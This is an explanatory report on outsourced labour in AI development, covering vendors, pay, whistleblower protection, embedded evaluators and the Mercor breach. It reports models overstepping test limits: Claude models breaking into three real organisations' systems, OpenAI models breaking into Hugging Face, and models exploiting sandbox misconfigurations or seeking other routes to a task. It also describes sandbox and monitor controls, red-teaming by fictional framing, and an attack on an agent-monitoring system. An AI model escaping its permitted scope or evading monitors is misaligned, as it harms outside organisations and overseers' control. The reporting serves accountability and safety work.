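# Outsourced Workforces in AI Development: Security, Safety Instructions and Accountability

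## Who does the outsourced work and how it is arranged

Labs, the companies that train frontier AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, buy much of the human work behind those models from outside firms, called vendors. An outsourced worker is anyone who does this work without being employed by the lab, whether as a vendor's employee, a subcontractor's employee or a freelancer. These workers write and grade the answers that models learn from, try to make models misbehave, test what models can do, and read what real users type. The work can give them access to unreleased models, safety rules and private conversations, so how a lab arranges it affects security as well as wages.

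Counts of the workforce are partial. The Dutch research nonprofit SOMO traced at least 30 intermediaries that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use for data work, including 18 used by Amazon (*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, 2026). *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, contract staff of all kinds became the majority of the global workforce in 2018, according to Fortune (2025).

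### Four kinds of work

Labelling means writing, ranking or grading model answers so that a lab can use the results in training. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reprinted a Guardian investigation for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies raters to Google. One worker said her screen showed a prompt and two answers, and she chose the answer that fitted the guidelines better and marked any violations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard training method, a lab collects many thousands of such choices, trains a second model to predict them, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers earn high predicted scores. Google, however, told the Guardian that its raters' judgments help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact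 our algorithms or models".

In a newer form of labelling, professionals are paid to write the marking scheme. A computer can check whether a piece of code runs, but there is no comparable check for whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. Labs therefore buy rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain, along with ideal answers. With a rubric, a lab can use software to do the marking and train the model by trial and error, much as it does with code. Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 people in this trade for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine that also appeared in Chinese, as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

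Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. A worker might present a request for bomb-making instructions as a scene in a novel and record whether the model complies. Workers for Mercor, a large vendor, do a milder version of this by writing "stumpers", requests that the model will get wrong. One retail specialist told Dzieza that she struggled for a long time to find an inventory dashboard that would make the models fail. A successful attack can become a training example, paired with the refusal or correction that the lab wanted. A serious enough failure also affects the decision to release the model.

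Evaluation tests what a model can do, and how it behaves, against a set task or standard. A recent Mercor listing, *Geophysics Expert* on AITraining.jobs, offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing benchmarks that test models on real mineral-exploration data. The lab's managers use the resulting score to judge whether the model has reached some level of skill, and the score need never be used in training. Labs also use outside evaluators, including vendors, nonprofits and public bodies, to test for dangerous abilities. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can hack. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, measures how long and difficult a task a model can finish on its own. Both rely on small specialist staffs rather than the crowds that labelling vendors use. Their findings go to the people who decide on release, and often into the safety report that a lab publishes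 with a model.

In content review, workers read real users' conversations or uploads to check quality or enforce rules. A Mercor worker whom Dzieza calls Katya scored a chatbot's conversations with real people on how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Many of these people were apparently Malaysians and Vietnamese practising their English. Companies can use scores like hers to measure quality or as training data. If a reviewer finds that a user has broken the rules, the company can remove the material or close the account.

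One person often does several of these jobs, and may not know this when hired. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, joined GlobalLogic as a writing analyst and began by working on meeting notes summarised by Gemini, Google's chatbot. She told Bansal that she ended up flagging violent and sexual output full time, which neither her job title nor the job description had mentioned.

### From the lab's specification to the reviewer

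Katya's first project at Mercor shows most of the chain between a lab and a worker, and other cases show the links she could not see.

The chain starts with a specification, in which the lab sets out the data it wants. The specification for Katya's project is not public, but a comparable request is. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* reports that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake AI asked contractors for actual files from their jobs, such as spreadsheets and presentations. Each file had to come with the request that led to it, such as a manager's instruction, and OpenAI preferred complex work that had taken a long time. It told contributors to remove confidential material first and pointed them to a ChatGPT-based tool for this. The lab knows which model the data is for, why it requested the data and how the data will be used in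 training. It pays the vendor and usually has no contract with the individual worker, but it can end the project, which has much the same effect on the worker as ending a contract.

The vendor turns the specification into project guidelines, which contain instructions, examples and a time allowance for each task. It may also hide the customer's identity. Mercor gives its projects code names, its managers speak only of "the client", and its contracts forbid workers who guess the client's name from sharing it, even with colleagues. Dias (2026) spent a year mapping platforms such as Appen and Telus, and describes the same practice in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*. Recruitment notices commonly gave the project a nickname and did not name the client, and workers often had to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accepted a task. One Telus project, "Spoofy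 Doo", paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage, for a buyer Dias could not identify. The customer is not always secret. GlobalLogic's raters knew that they were working on Gemini, and staff at Sama, a San Francisco firm with offices in Nairobi, worked in Meta's own software.

A separate company may do the recruiting. Katya saw a LinkedIn post in which a firm called Crossing Hurdles promised copywriting work from $45 an hour. The firm sent her to Mercor, where an AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her résumé. Some weeks later, Mercor offered her work on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software.

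Vendors hire workers on different terms. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) explains that Outlier, the platform of the vendor Scale AI, hires workers as independent contractors and pays them by the task, whereas Sama employed its staff. Independent contractors are self-employed and lack most of the legal rights of employees.

The extra layer of subcontracting can also lower workers' pay. GlobalLogic hires some of its "super raters", the more specialised of its two grades, directly and others through subcontractors. According to *Google Reportedly Lays Off Hundreds of AI Workers Amid Labor Rights Disputes*, a trade-press summary of Wired's reporting, some super raters earned up to $32 an hour, while others doing similar work through subcontractors earned as little as $18. These figures come from workers' accounts and are the two ends of the range, so the typical gap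 is probably smaller than $14.

Mercor then added Katya to a Slack channel where several hundred people were working on the same project. She invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote the ideal answer to each, and listed the criteria that made it ideal. A single task took hours. She could see the guidelines and her own tasks, but nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. On Mercor projects, a program called Insightful records workers' time to the second and monitors their computer activity. Insider risk, the chance that someone with legitimate access misuses it, sells it or loses control of it, grows with the number of people who have access. A vendor such as Mercor, which has had a data breach, can put hundreds of people on one project.

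Katya's finished tasks went to a reviewer, who was also an outsourced worker. Some people at Mercor only grade rubrics that others have written. At GlobalLogic, a second rater receives the same case, and if the two disagree, they meet to settle it. One rater told Bansal that "the more domineering of the two" would bully the other into changing their answer. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom Bansal also interviewed, thinks that such meetings can improve accuracy, but that raters with more motivation or more cultural capital, such as education, may sway the result. A label that has passed review is therefore one that two people agreed on, but the lab cannot easily tell from the label whether one pressured the other.

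Reviewers and managers also check whether workers are using AI, which counts as cheating because vendors sell human judgment and models trained on other models' output tend to get worse. Schwartz relates 404 Media's finding that several contractors on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for it. But deadlines push workers to use AI. The retail specialist with the dashboards saw the time she was allowed for each task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She then switched off Insightful and asked two chatbots how to defeat them.

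The lab pays the vendor, which pays the worker, sometimes through a subcontractor. Each party above the worker can end the worker's job. Mercor's supervisors threaten to take slow workers off a project, and one worker told Dzieza that some colleagues had mentioned in the channel that a task had overrun and were gone the next day. Clients can end whole projects. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Vendors face the same uncertainty on a larger scale, since a few customers often dominate their business. Dias cites a case in which one big technology company accounted for 48% of a data-work firm's profits.

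Meta's break with Sama is an example of outsourcing in which the workers are employees. In April 2026 Meta ended its engagement with Sama in Nairobi, and Sama gave notice of redundancy to 1,108 people (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). One of them, whom Arends calls Grace, had clocked in each night on Sama's attendance software and then worked under a Meta system that, she said, tracked everything from productivity to bathroom breaks. Meta held that Sama was the employer. The law can also hold a client like Meta responsible for workers as a "joint employer" if it shares control over their work, but the legal tests for this differ between countries.

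### The main vendors and what they pay

Mercor has risen faster than any other vendor. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a recruitment platform for software engineers, and by 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients. Mercor says it has about 30,000 professionals actively working each week. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of November 2025, reports that Mercor pays out more than $1.5 million a day and advertises contract work at $20 to $185 an hour. If the workforce and payout figures applied at the same time, and Mercor paid out that amount seven days a week, the average worker received roughly $350 a week. That is less than two hours' pay at the top advertised rate, so either most workers earn near the bottom of the range or, more likely, most get only a few hours of work a week.

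Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, but this figure is not comparable to Mercor's because it counts a pool of qualified people rather than those working in a given week. Scale's platform Outlier has drawn sharper criticism. A report covered in Ciraolo's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) accuses Outlier of luring people with false promises of flexible and well-paid work, underpaying and tracking them, and passing their data to third parties without consent. Scale told SOMO that such platforms offer flexible earnings to people who choose when and how much they work.

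Surge AI, which also recruits through the platform DataAnnotation, advertises some of the highest rates. The Slashdot summary mentions up to $1,000 an hour for the expertise of start-up chief executives and venture capitalists. The job board AITraining.jobs reports in *The AI Training Rate Card* that on 4 December 2026 Surge's median advertised rate for US residents in law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour, compared with $24 at the lowest-paying platform for the same class of work.

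GlobalLogic began work on Google's AI products in 2023 with 25 super raters and expanded the team to almost 2,000, most of them in the United States. By September 2025, after rolling layoffs, super raters and the less specialised "generalist" raters together numbered about 1,500. Starting pay was $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for super raters. All these figures come from workers, and GlobalLogic declined to comment to Bansal.

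Sama's wages were much lower. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that scores companies on working conditions, counted over 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya and about 300 in Uganda. In August 2025 Sama set its minimum pay in Kenya at 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. It tied contracts to the length of client projects and gave no one a permanent contract, even after several years' service. Fairwork gave Sama three points out of ten, based partly on interviews with 32 workers whom it did not choose as a representative sample. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Sama was winding down and selling its assets, so little of that workforce is likely to remain.

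Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people take home. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Communications Workers of America union with the nonprofit TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for such waiting. A union's respondents may well be more discontented than the average worker, but Dzieza heard similar accounts from workers with much higher nominal rates. Katya's third project resembled her first but required more work in the same time and paid $8 an hour less. Another Mercor worker, a television writer, stopped the timer whenever he exceeded the time allowed and finished the task unpaid.

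## Four views on outsourcing AI work

Labs, labour groups, security specialists and evaluators disagree about what is wrong with outsourcing AI work, and some see little wrong with it. One view is that outsourcing is sound as long as the lab holds its vendors to strict terms. A second is that it removes accountability unless workers gain legal rights and a protected way to raise concerns. A third is that only vetted lab employees should do the most sensitive work. A fourth is that evaluation should be done by people outside the lab's control who have guaranteed access and legal protection.

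People who hold these views disagree partly because they have different work in mind. Labour groups mostly mean labelling and content review, which employ large workforces, while the argument over evaluators' access concerns small specialist teams. Someone can therefore hold more than one view, as Anthropic does. It uses vendors under contract and has also invited independent evaluators into the company.

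### Outsourcing under strict terms

The labs are the main defenders of outsourcing, partly because it gives them more varied tests. A test can only find the weaknesses that its designer thought to look for. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges that required a model to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information, and it added others as its models improved. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) credits outside partners with providing scenarios "more diverse than we could build alone" and an independent assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly says that outside assessors help to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

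Labs also outsource to get expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry group, points out that a lab may lack the knowledge or data to test its models in highly specialised or classified fields. Labs may also lack the experts they need for labelling, and often need each one only briefly. A lab that wants a geophysicist's judgment for three weeks has little reason to employ one, and a vendor such as Mercor can probably find one quickly. Vendors also say, as Scale AI told SOMO, that the flexibility suits workers.

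Defenders of this view accept that outsourcing can go badly. Anthropic's statement making the case for outside partners also disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests in an environment run by the vendor Irregular. Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on" rather than concluding that it should bring the tests in-house, and argued that a vendor's infrastructure needs the same increase in monitoring and hardening as a lab's own.

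A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out the terms for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the tester must run the model in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and must verify this isolation before each evaluation. Before a run, the tester has the model try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision. The tester also confirms that the challenge can be solved, because a model that cannot finish a task often looks for another way to do it. Prompts must state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not as descriptions of the environment, which may be false. During the run, an automated monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the agreed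 scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise. Anthropic had paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them on these terms, which it says it also follows internally.

OpenAI responded similarly when its own models went beyond the limits of tests run by Irregular and by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) committed to reviewing how it agrees the scope of a test, when it permits internet access, what isolation and password practices it expects, and how quickly a tester must report an incident. It planned to keep working with both organisations. Irregular began writing a white paper on how to contain such tests.

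This position treats a failure as something a lab can diagnose and repair, which is its strength. If an open network connection and a misleading prompt caused the trouble, a checklist that covers both is a reasonable response, and a lab can impose it on every tester at once. But Anthropic's published terms cover a narrow class of vendor, and much less is public about the terms on which labs buy labelling. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scored OpenAI at zero for disclosing the instructions it gives to its five largest sources of human-generated data, and at zero for disclosing how those workers are paid, where they are and what labour protections they have. OpenAI may well hold these vendors to strict terms in private, but outsiders cannot check.

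### Legal rights and a protected way to speak

Labour and whistleblower groups doubt that a contract between a lab and a vendor can protect anyone else, since the worker is not a party to it. When something goes wrong, each company can say the other is responsible, as Meta did over Sama's staff in Nairobi. SOMO blames the technology companies for the unfair terms that data workers face. Dias wants those companies to be held accountable for the work they buy. The Communications Workers of America has documented low pay and unpaid waiting time.

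Besides this labour argument, there is a safety argument that would hold even if the workers were very well paid. A person who grades a model's answers or reads its conversations may notice a dangerous failure before anyone at the lab does. If she is an independent contractor bound by a non-disclosure agreement, her safest course is to say nothing. The lab then doesn't get a warning it might have wanted, and the public doesn't learn about a failure that the lab might have preferred to keep quiet.

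An expert panel that advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on regulating frontier models accepted much of this. In June 2025 it stressed the value of insiders in exposing misconduct and systemic risks. According to the San Francisco Public Press, it recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers in technology cases, backed an early draft of the state law that followed, SB 53, but objected when legislators narrowed its protection to certain safety employees. Margaux Ewen, who directs the group's protection programme, argued that the broadest definition of a whistleblower always best protects both the person who speaks and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns for transparency, had wanted protections that were "fairly broad and fairly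 standard".

Rosenberg's "standard" is important to the case. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, cars and railways, and found that those laws protect contractors who report a safety hazard. On this view, AI workers need only the protection that contractors in other dangerous industries already have.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, favour a bill from Senator Chuck Grassley that would protect anyone at an AI company who discloses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Most American whistleblower law for private companies protects people who report a breach of the law, but many of the dangers that worry people at AI labs are not yet illegal. The three writers consider the version that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed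 in June 2026, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, stronger because it extends to contractors. They also want Congress to act early, since it wrote the equivalent rules for finance only after Enron collapsed and again after the 2008 crisis. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies.

Their leading example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher employed by OpenAI, who in 2024 risked losing nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An outsourced worker doesn't have that much money at stake, but is also much less likely to attract the press.

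Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, defends protecting a narrower group of whistleblowers. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify, more of them may use the protection unfairly, and that labs have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. This objection deserves some weight because a single vendor project can involve several hundred people. It is weaker against a rule that protects only reports to a regulator, which can keep the information confidential. The concern about trade secrets also applies only if outsourced workers know some, and in that case they probably know things worth reporting.

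A harder problem for this view is that many workers understand very little of what they see. A legal right to report danger would have done little for Katya, the Mercor worker, unless someone had also told her what the work was for. This is a reason to ask for disclosure as well as protection.

### Keeping the most sensitive work inside the lab

A lab could avoid many of these difficulties by hiring the people it relies on as employees. It would not need to do this for every task, but the case is strongest for jobs that involve unreleased models, models without their safeguards, detailed instructions on dangerous subjects, or users' private conversations. xAI, Elon Musk's company, has done this in labelling, with "AI tutors" on its own staff who write and grade answers. The arguments for going further appear mostly in documents that labs and researchers wrote for other purposes.

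The Frontier Model Forum welcomes outside assessors but says they cannot replace internal safety processes, because internal teams know their systems and how those systems were developed. Unlike an employee, a freelancer who does not know the client's name cannot ask the engineer who trained the model about a strange result.

Control over access is probably the stronger argument for in-house work. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort. It cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic concluded that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Supporters of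 in-house work can cite this as a case of a lab securing what it controlled but overlooking what it had handed to others. When Anthropic later reviewed recent evaluations run in its own sandboxes, it found configuration errors that models had used, but no case of a model compromising an outside system.

Employment also settles who is responsible, because a lab that employs its reviewers cannot point to another company as their employer. Staff in qualifying safety roles have at least the limited protection of SB 53.

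Keeping work in-house does not guarantee safety, however. The most serious of the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in OpenAI's internal testing. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Kokotajlo was an employee, and his equity gave the company a hold over him. A lab that employed a team the size of GlobalLogic's would also have to do the hiring and layoffs itself. The case for keeping work in-house is most persuasive for a few hundred people in the most exposed jobs, and much less so for labelling as a whole.

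### Moving evaluation out of the lab's control

An employee who finds that a model is dangerous reports it to a company that wants to sell the model. For this reason, many researchers want a model's safety to be judged by people whom the lab cannot choose, dismiss or sue. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed an early version of this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). AI companies would commit to a legal safe harbor, promising not to take legal action against researchers who test their models in good faith, and a technical one, promising not to suspend researchers' accounts for such testing. Anyone who was suspended could appeal. Independent bodies, such as universities, would decide which researchers qualified, because a company might otherwise admit a handful of partners and exclude its critics. The title of a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation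 Is Not Enough*, states the wider position.

Protection from lawsuits is of limited use to an evaluator who has little access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on earlier studies to argue that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that many rigorous audits need more than the ability to send a model questions and read its replies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits that were external mainly in name, because the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a remedy from other industries, where independent auditors examine confidential information and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concedes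 that more access means more people who could leak, but it treats a leak as unlikely and looks to technical safeguards and the precautions of other industries.

Evaluators now also think that testing a finished model is not enough. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, gives three reasons in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst risks arise while a lab uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour in the test harder to trust.

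The current proposal is therefore to "embed" evaluators, giving them roughly the access of an employee, usually in the lab's own offices. They would work physically closer to the lab than outside testers normally have, but control over what they examine and publish is meant to shift away from the lab. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They trace the first AI example to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. They want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a right to take serious concerns to the lab's board. They also borrow from the security case for in-house work, proposing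 that the lab could vet evaluators, limit what they take off site and restrict where they work afterwards.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for:

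- evaluators that no lab owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the lab, and whose pay does not depend on what they find;
- several evaluating organisations at each lab, free to disagree in public;
- openness about methods, findings and the terms of access, with redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security or privacy;
- protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding;
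- access equal to that of the senior employees who do comparable work.

The arrangements so far meet these conditions only in part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic could veto publication of METR staff's assessment of a section of its August risk report, although it removed nothing. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) three weeks later. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it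 could help other developers, so readers could see only part of the basis for METR's conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and the work but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

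Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who want independent evaluation themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, signed the Forum's letter and two months later co-wrote *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper warns that evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a few companies and that embedding may get everyone used to evaluation on the labs' terms. It proposes separating the party that pays from the party that evaluates, and testing AI where people use it. A model may need no independent check when it drafts emails but may well need one when it screens job applicants.

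Nobody has solved the conflict of interest that money creates. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic stresses that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and its October update lists independence among an evaluator's needs. Even so, a firm that builds a business of this size alongside the lab has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with it.

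So far, few evaluators have access that a lab cannot withdraw. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state certify verification organisations, but no company has to use one.

### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how to weigh a trade secret against a warning, but much of it depends on facts.

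Whether vendors leak matters most when a lab is choosing between strict terms for vendors and in-house work. If breaches and disloyal insiders at vendors have exposed little of importance, hiring thousands of labellers would be an expensive way to solve a small problem. If they have exposed training methods or unreleased models, a lab needs a better reason than convenience to keep sending such material to vendors.

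A lab's safety instructions pass through a vendor, a hurried worker and a reviewer, and may be distorted along the way. Strict terms are worth less if that happens. Hiring the workers directly would reduce the number of steps, but it would not give them more time.

The case for outside evaluation depends on outside tests being reliable, and access alone does not guarantee that. An independent evaluator can still misconfigure a test, run out of time or misread a result. The relevant comparison is with the lab's own tests, which have also failed.

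Outsourcing also raises the question of who is accountable to users and workers. Users may not expect a freelancer at another company to read their conversations, and workers may not know which company the law would treat as their employer. The case for new rights is stronger if each company can pass responsibility to the next, but weaker than its supporters think if existing privacy and employment law already makes labs accountable.

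Whistleblower groups believe that outsourced workers see things worth reporting and that the law does too little to protect them from losing their livelihood if they report danger. Both claims need checking against cases and statutes. The same question applies to evaluators, since a tester who depends on a lab for access and income also has reasons to keep quiet.

Finally, the defence of outsourcing under strict terms relies heavily on the security standards that companies already apply to their suppliers. A standard can require a vendor to encrypt its files and screen its staff, but freelancers do much of the outsourced work at home on their own computers, and they may have been hired through a recruiter and a subcontractor the lab has never dealt with. It is unclear whether the requirements reach these freelancers and whether anyone checks compliance.

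## Do breaches and insiders at vendors expose the labs?

Vendors have let labs' confidential material leak. The largest known case is a break-in at Mercor in March 2026, which began with a piece of free software. The security case for in-house work also partly assumes that vendors protect secrets less well than labs do, which is harder to establish.

### The Mercor breach

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that it is downloaded 97 million times a month. Programs that use LiteLLM usually hold the keys to several paid AI services, which makes the library an attractive target for attackers.

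A hacking group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it stole the login details of someone who maintained the LiteLLM library. The group used those details to publish two altered versions of the library on the public site from which programmers install Python software. The altered versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. On any computer that installed one, hidden code collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers.

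Forty minutes was enough because the stolen credentials kept working afterwards. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) relays findings by the security firm Wiz that TeamPCP ran a program to check which credentials were still valid, and began mapping a victim's cloud systems within 24 hours of finding a working one. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected workers, confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. The Next Web dates the altered versions to 27 March, but Mercor's earlier date is more likely to be right, since Hartman reports that LiteLLM's developers had stopped issuing new versions by 25 March.

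On 31 March, Mercor became the first organisation to confirm publicly that the campaign had hit it. It told Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. By then an extortion gang called Lapsus$ had claimed the theft and posted samples, which appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, though researchers at Wiz believed the gang was working with TeamPCP. Lapsus$ later put the data up for auction.

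Most reports say about four terabytes of data were stolen. That figure comes from Lapsus$, but Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reported the gang's claim as only hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor published its own findings in June (Mercor, 2026), but they do not answer several of the claims.

| | What Mercor has confirmed | What others claim |
|---|---|---|
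| Way in | Malware in LiteLLM gave an intruder access to some systems | The intruder used a stolen credential for Mercor's private network, according to reports that Hartman cites |
| Amount taken | The intruder downloaded data; Mercor gives no total | Lapsus$: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
| Workers | The breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of nearly five million experts, with no evidence of fraud | Plaintiffs: more than 40,000 people exposed |
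| Labs | The impact on customer information was "very limited" | Unconfirmed reports that Nolan cites: customers' datasets and details of secret projects |

The two accounts of the harm to workers could both be accurate. The plaintiffs' figure of 40,000 people would be less than 1% of five million, which is consistent with Mercor's "very limited subset". That figure comes from one of at least seven class actions that workers and others had filed by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

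The labs reacted differently. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a Wired report summarised by The Next Web. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure by 4 April, and Google was apparently still assessing its own.

When Mercor closed its investigation on 25 June, it announced that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". This seems to conflict with Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which reports that Meta had ended its work with Mercor after a security review. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or Meta may have resumed work in the spring and then stopped permanently. Teiss gives no date for Meta's decision.

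Mercor gave each customer the findings that concerned it, so the labs that stayed knew more than the public. Their decision to stay is some evidence that the damage was tolerable, but it is weak because a lab partway through a training project may have nowhere else to buy the same work at short notice.

### What a rival could learn from the files

The amount of data stolen is a poor guide to the harm done to labs. By Lapsus$'s own figures, nearly three-quarters of it is interview videos and identity documents, which matter a great deal to the people in them but are of little use to a rival developer. Project files are much smaller, and ten thousand rubrics of a few pages each would fit in less than a gigabyte.

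A rival that had those rubrics and the matching requests could still train its own model on them without paying any experts. If each task took five hours at $45 an hour, the advertised starting rate for Katya's first project, the rival would save $2.25 million in wages on 10,000 tasks. That is a small sum for a leading lab, given that Meta forecast capital spending of at least $115 billion for 2026.

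The methods behind the files are probably worth more than the files. The Next Web says the breach may have exposed criteria for selecting data, labelling protocols and training strategies, and argues that a competitor can copy a dataset more easily than a method. A lab usually arrives at a method after trying others that failed. For example, a lab's project files might show that it first asked accountants to give each answer a single score, found the scores unreliable, and switched to rubrics with 30 separate criteria. A rival that read the files could start with the rubrics.

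Project files can also reveal a lab's plans and its models' weaknesses. A large order for tasks in mineral exploration suggests that the lab wants to sell to mining companies. A collection of "stumpers" shows which requests its models get wrong. Leaked evaluation questions can become useless, because another developer may train on them, even by accident, and its model's score then partly measures memory. Instructions on what a model should refuse, such as the guidelines that leaked from the vendor Surge AI, could help people get around those refusals.

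A stolen protocol loses value within months because labs change their methods often. A large American lab that knowingly trained on stolen files would also risk a serious lawsuit and would have to trust its staff to keep quiet. The most likely buyer is therefore a developer that American courts cannot easily reach.

Mercor thinks its customers lost little because many of them have the work done on their own platforms. That is plausible, and it would keep finished tasks away from an intruder. But Mercor's workers discuss projects in Slack channels that Mercor runs, and Lapsus$'s samples appeared to include Slack messages. So project instructions, and arguments about how to apply them, could be on Mercor's systems even if every completed task was on the lab's.

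The other worry is that Mercor works for several labs at once. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all been clients. Suppose, for illustration, that any vendor has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The expected number of exposed labs is then 0.2 a year, whether four labs share one vendor or each use a different one. But with a shared vendor, there is a 1 in 20 chance that all four labs lose files together, compared with 1 in 160,000 if they use four vendors whose breaches are independent.

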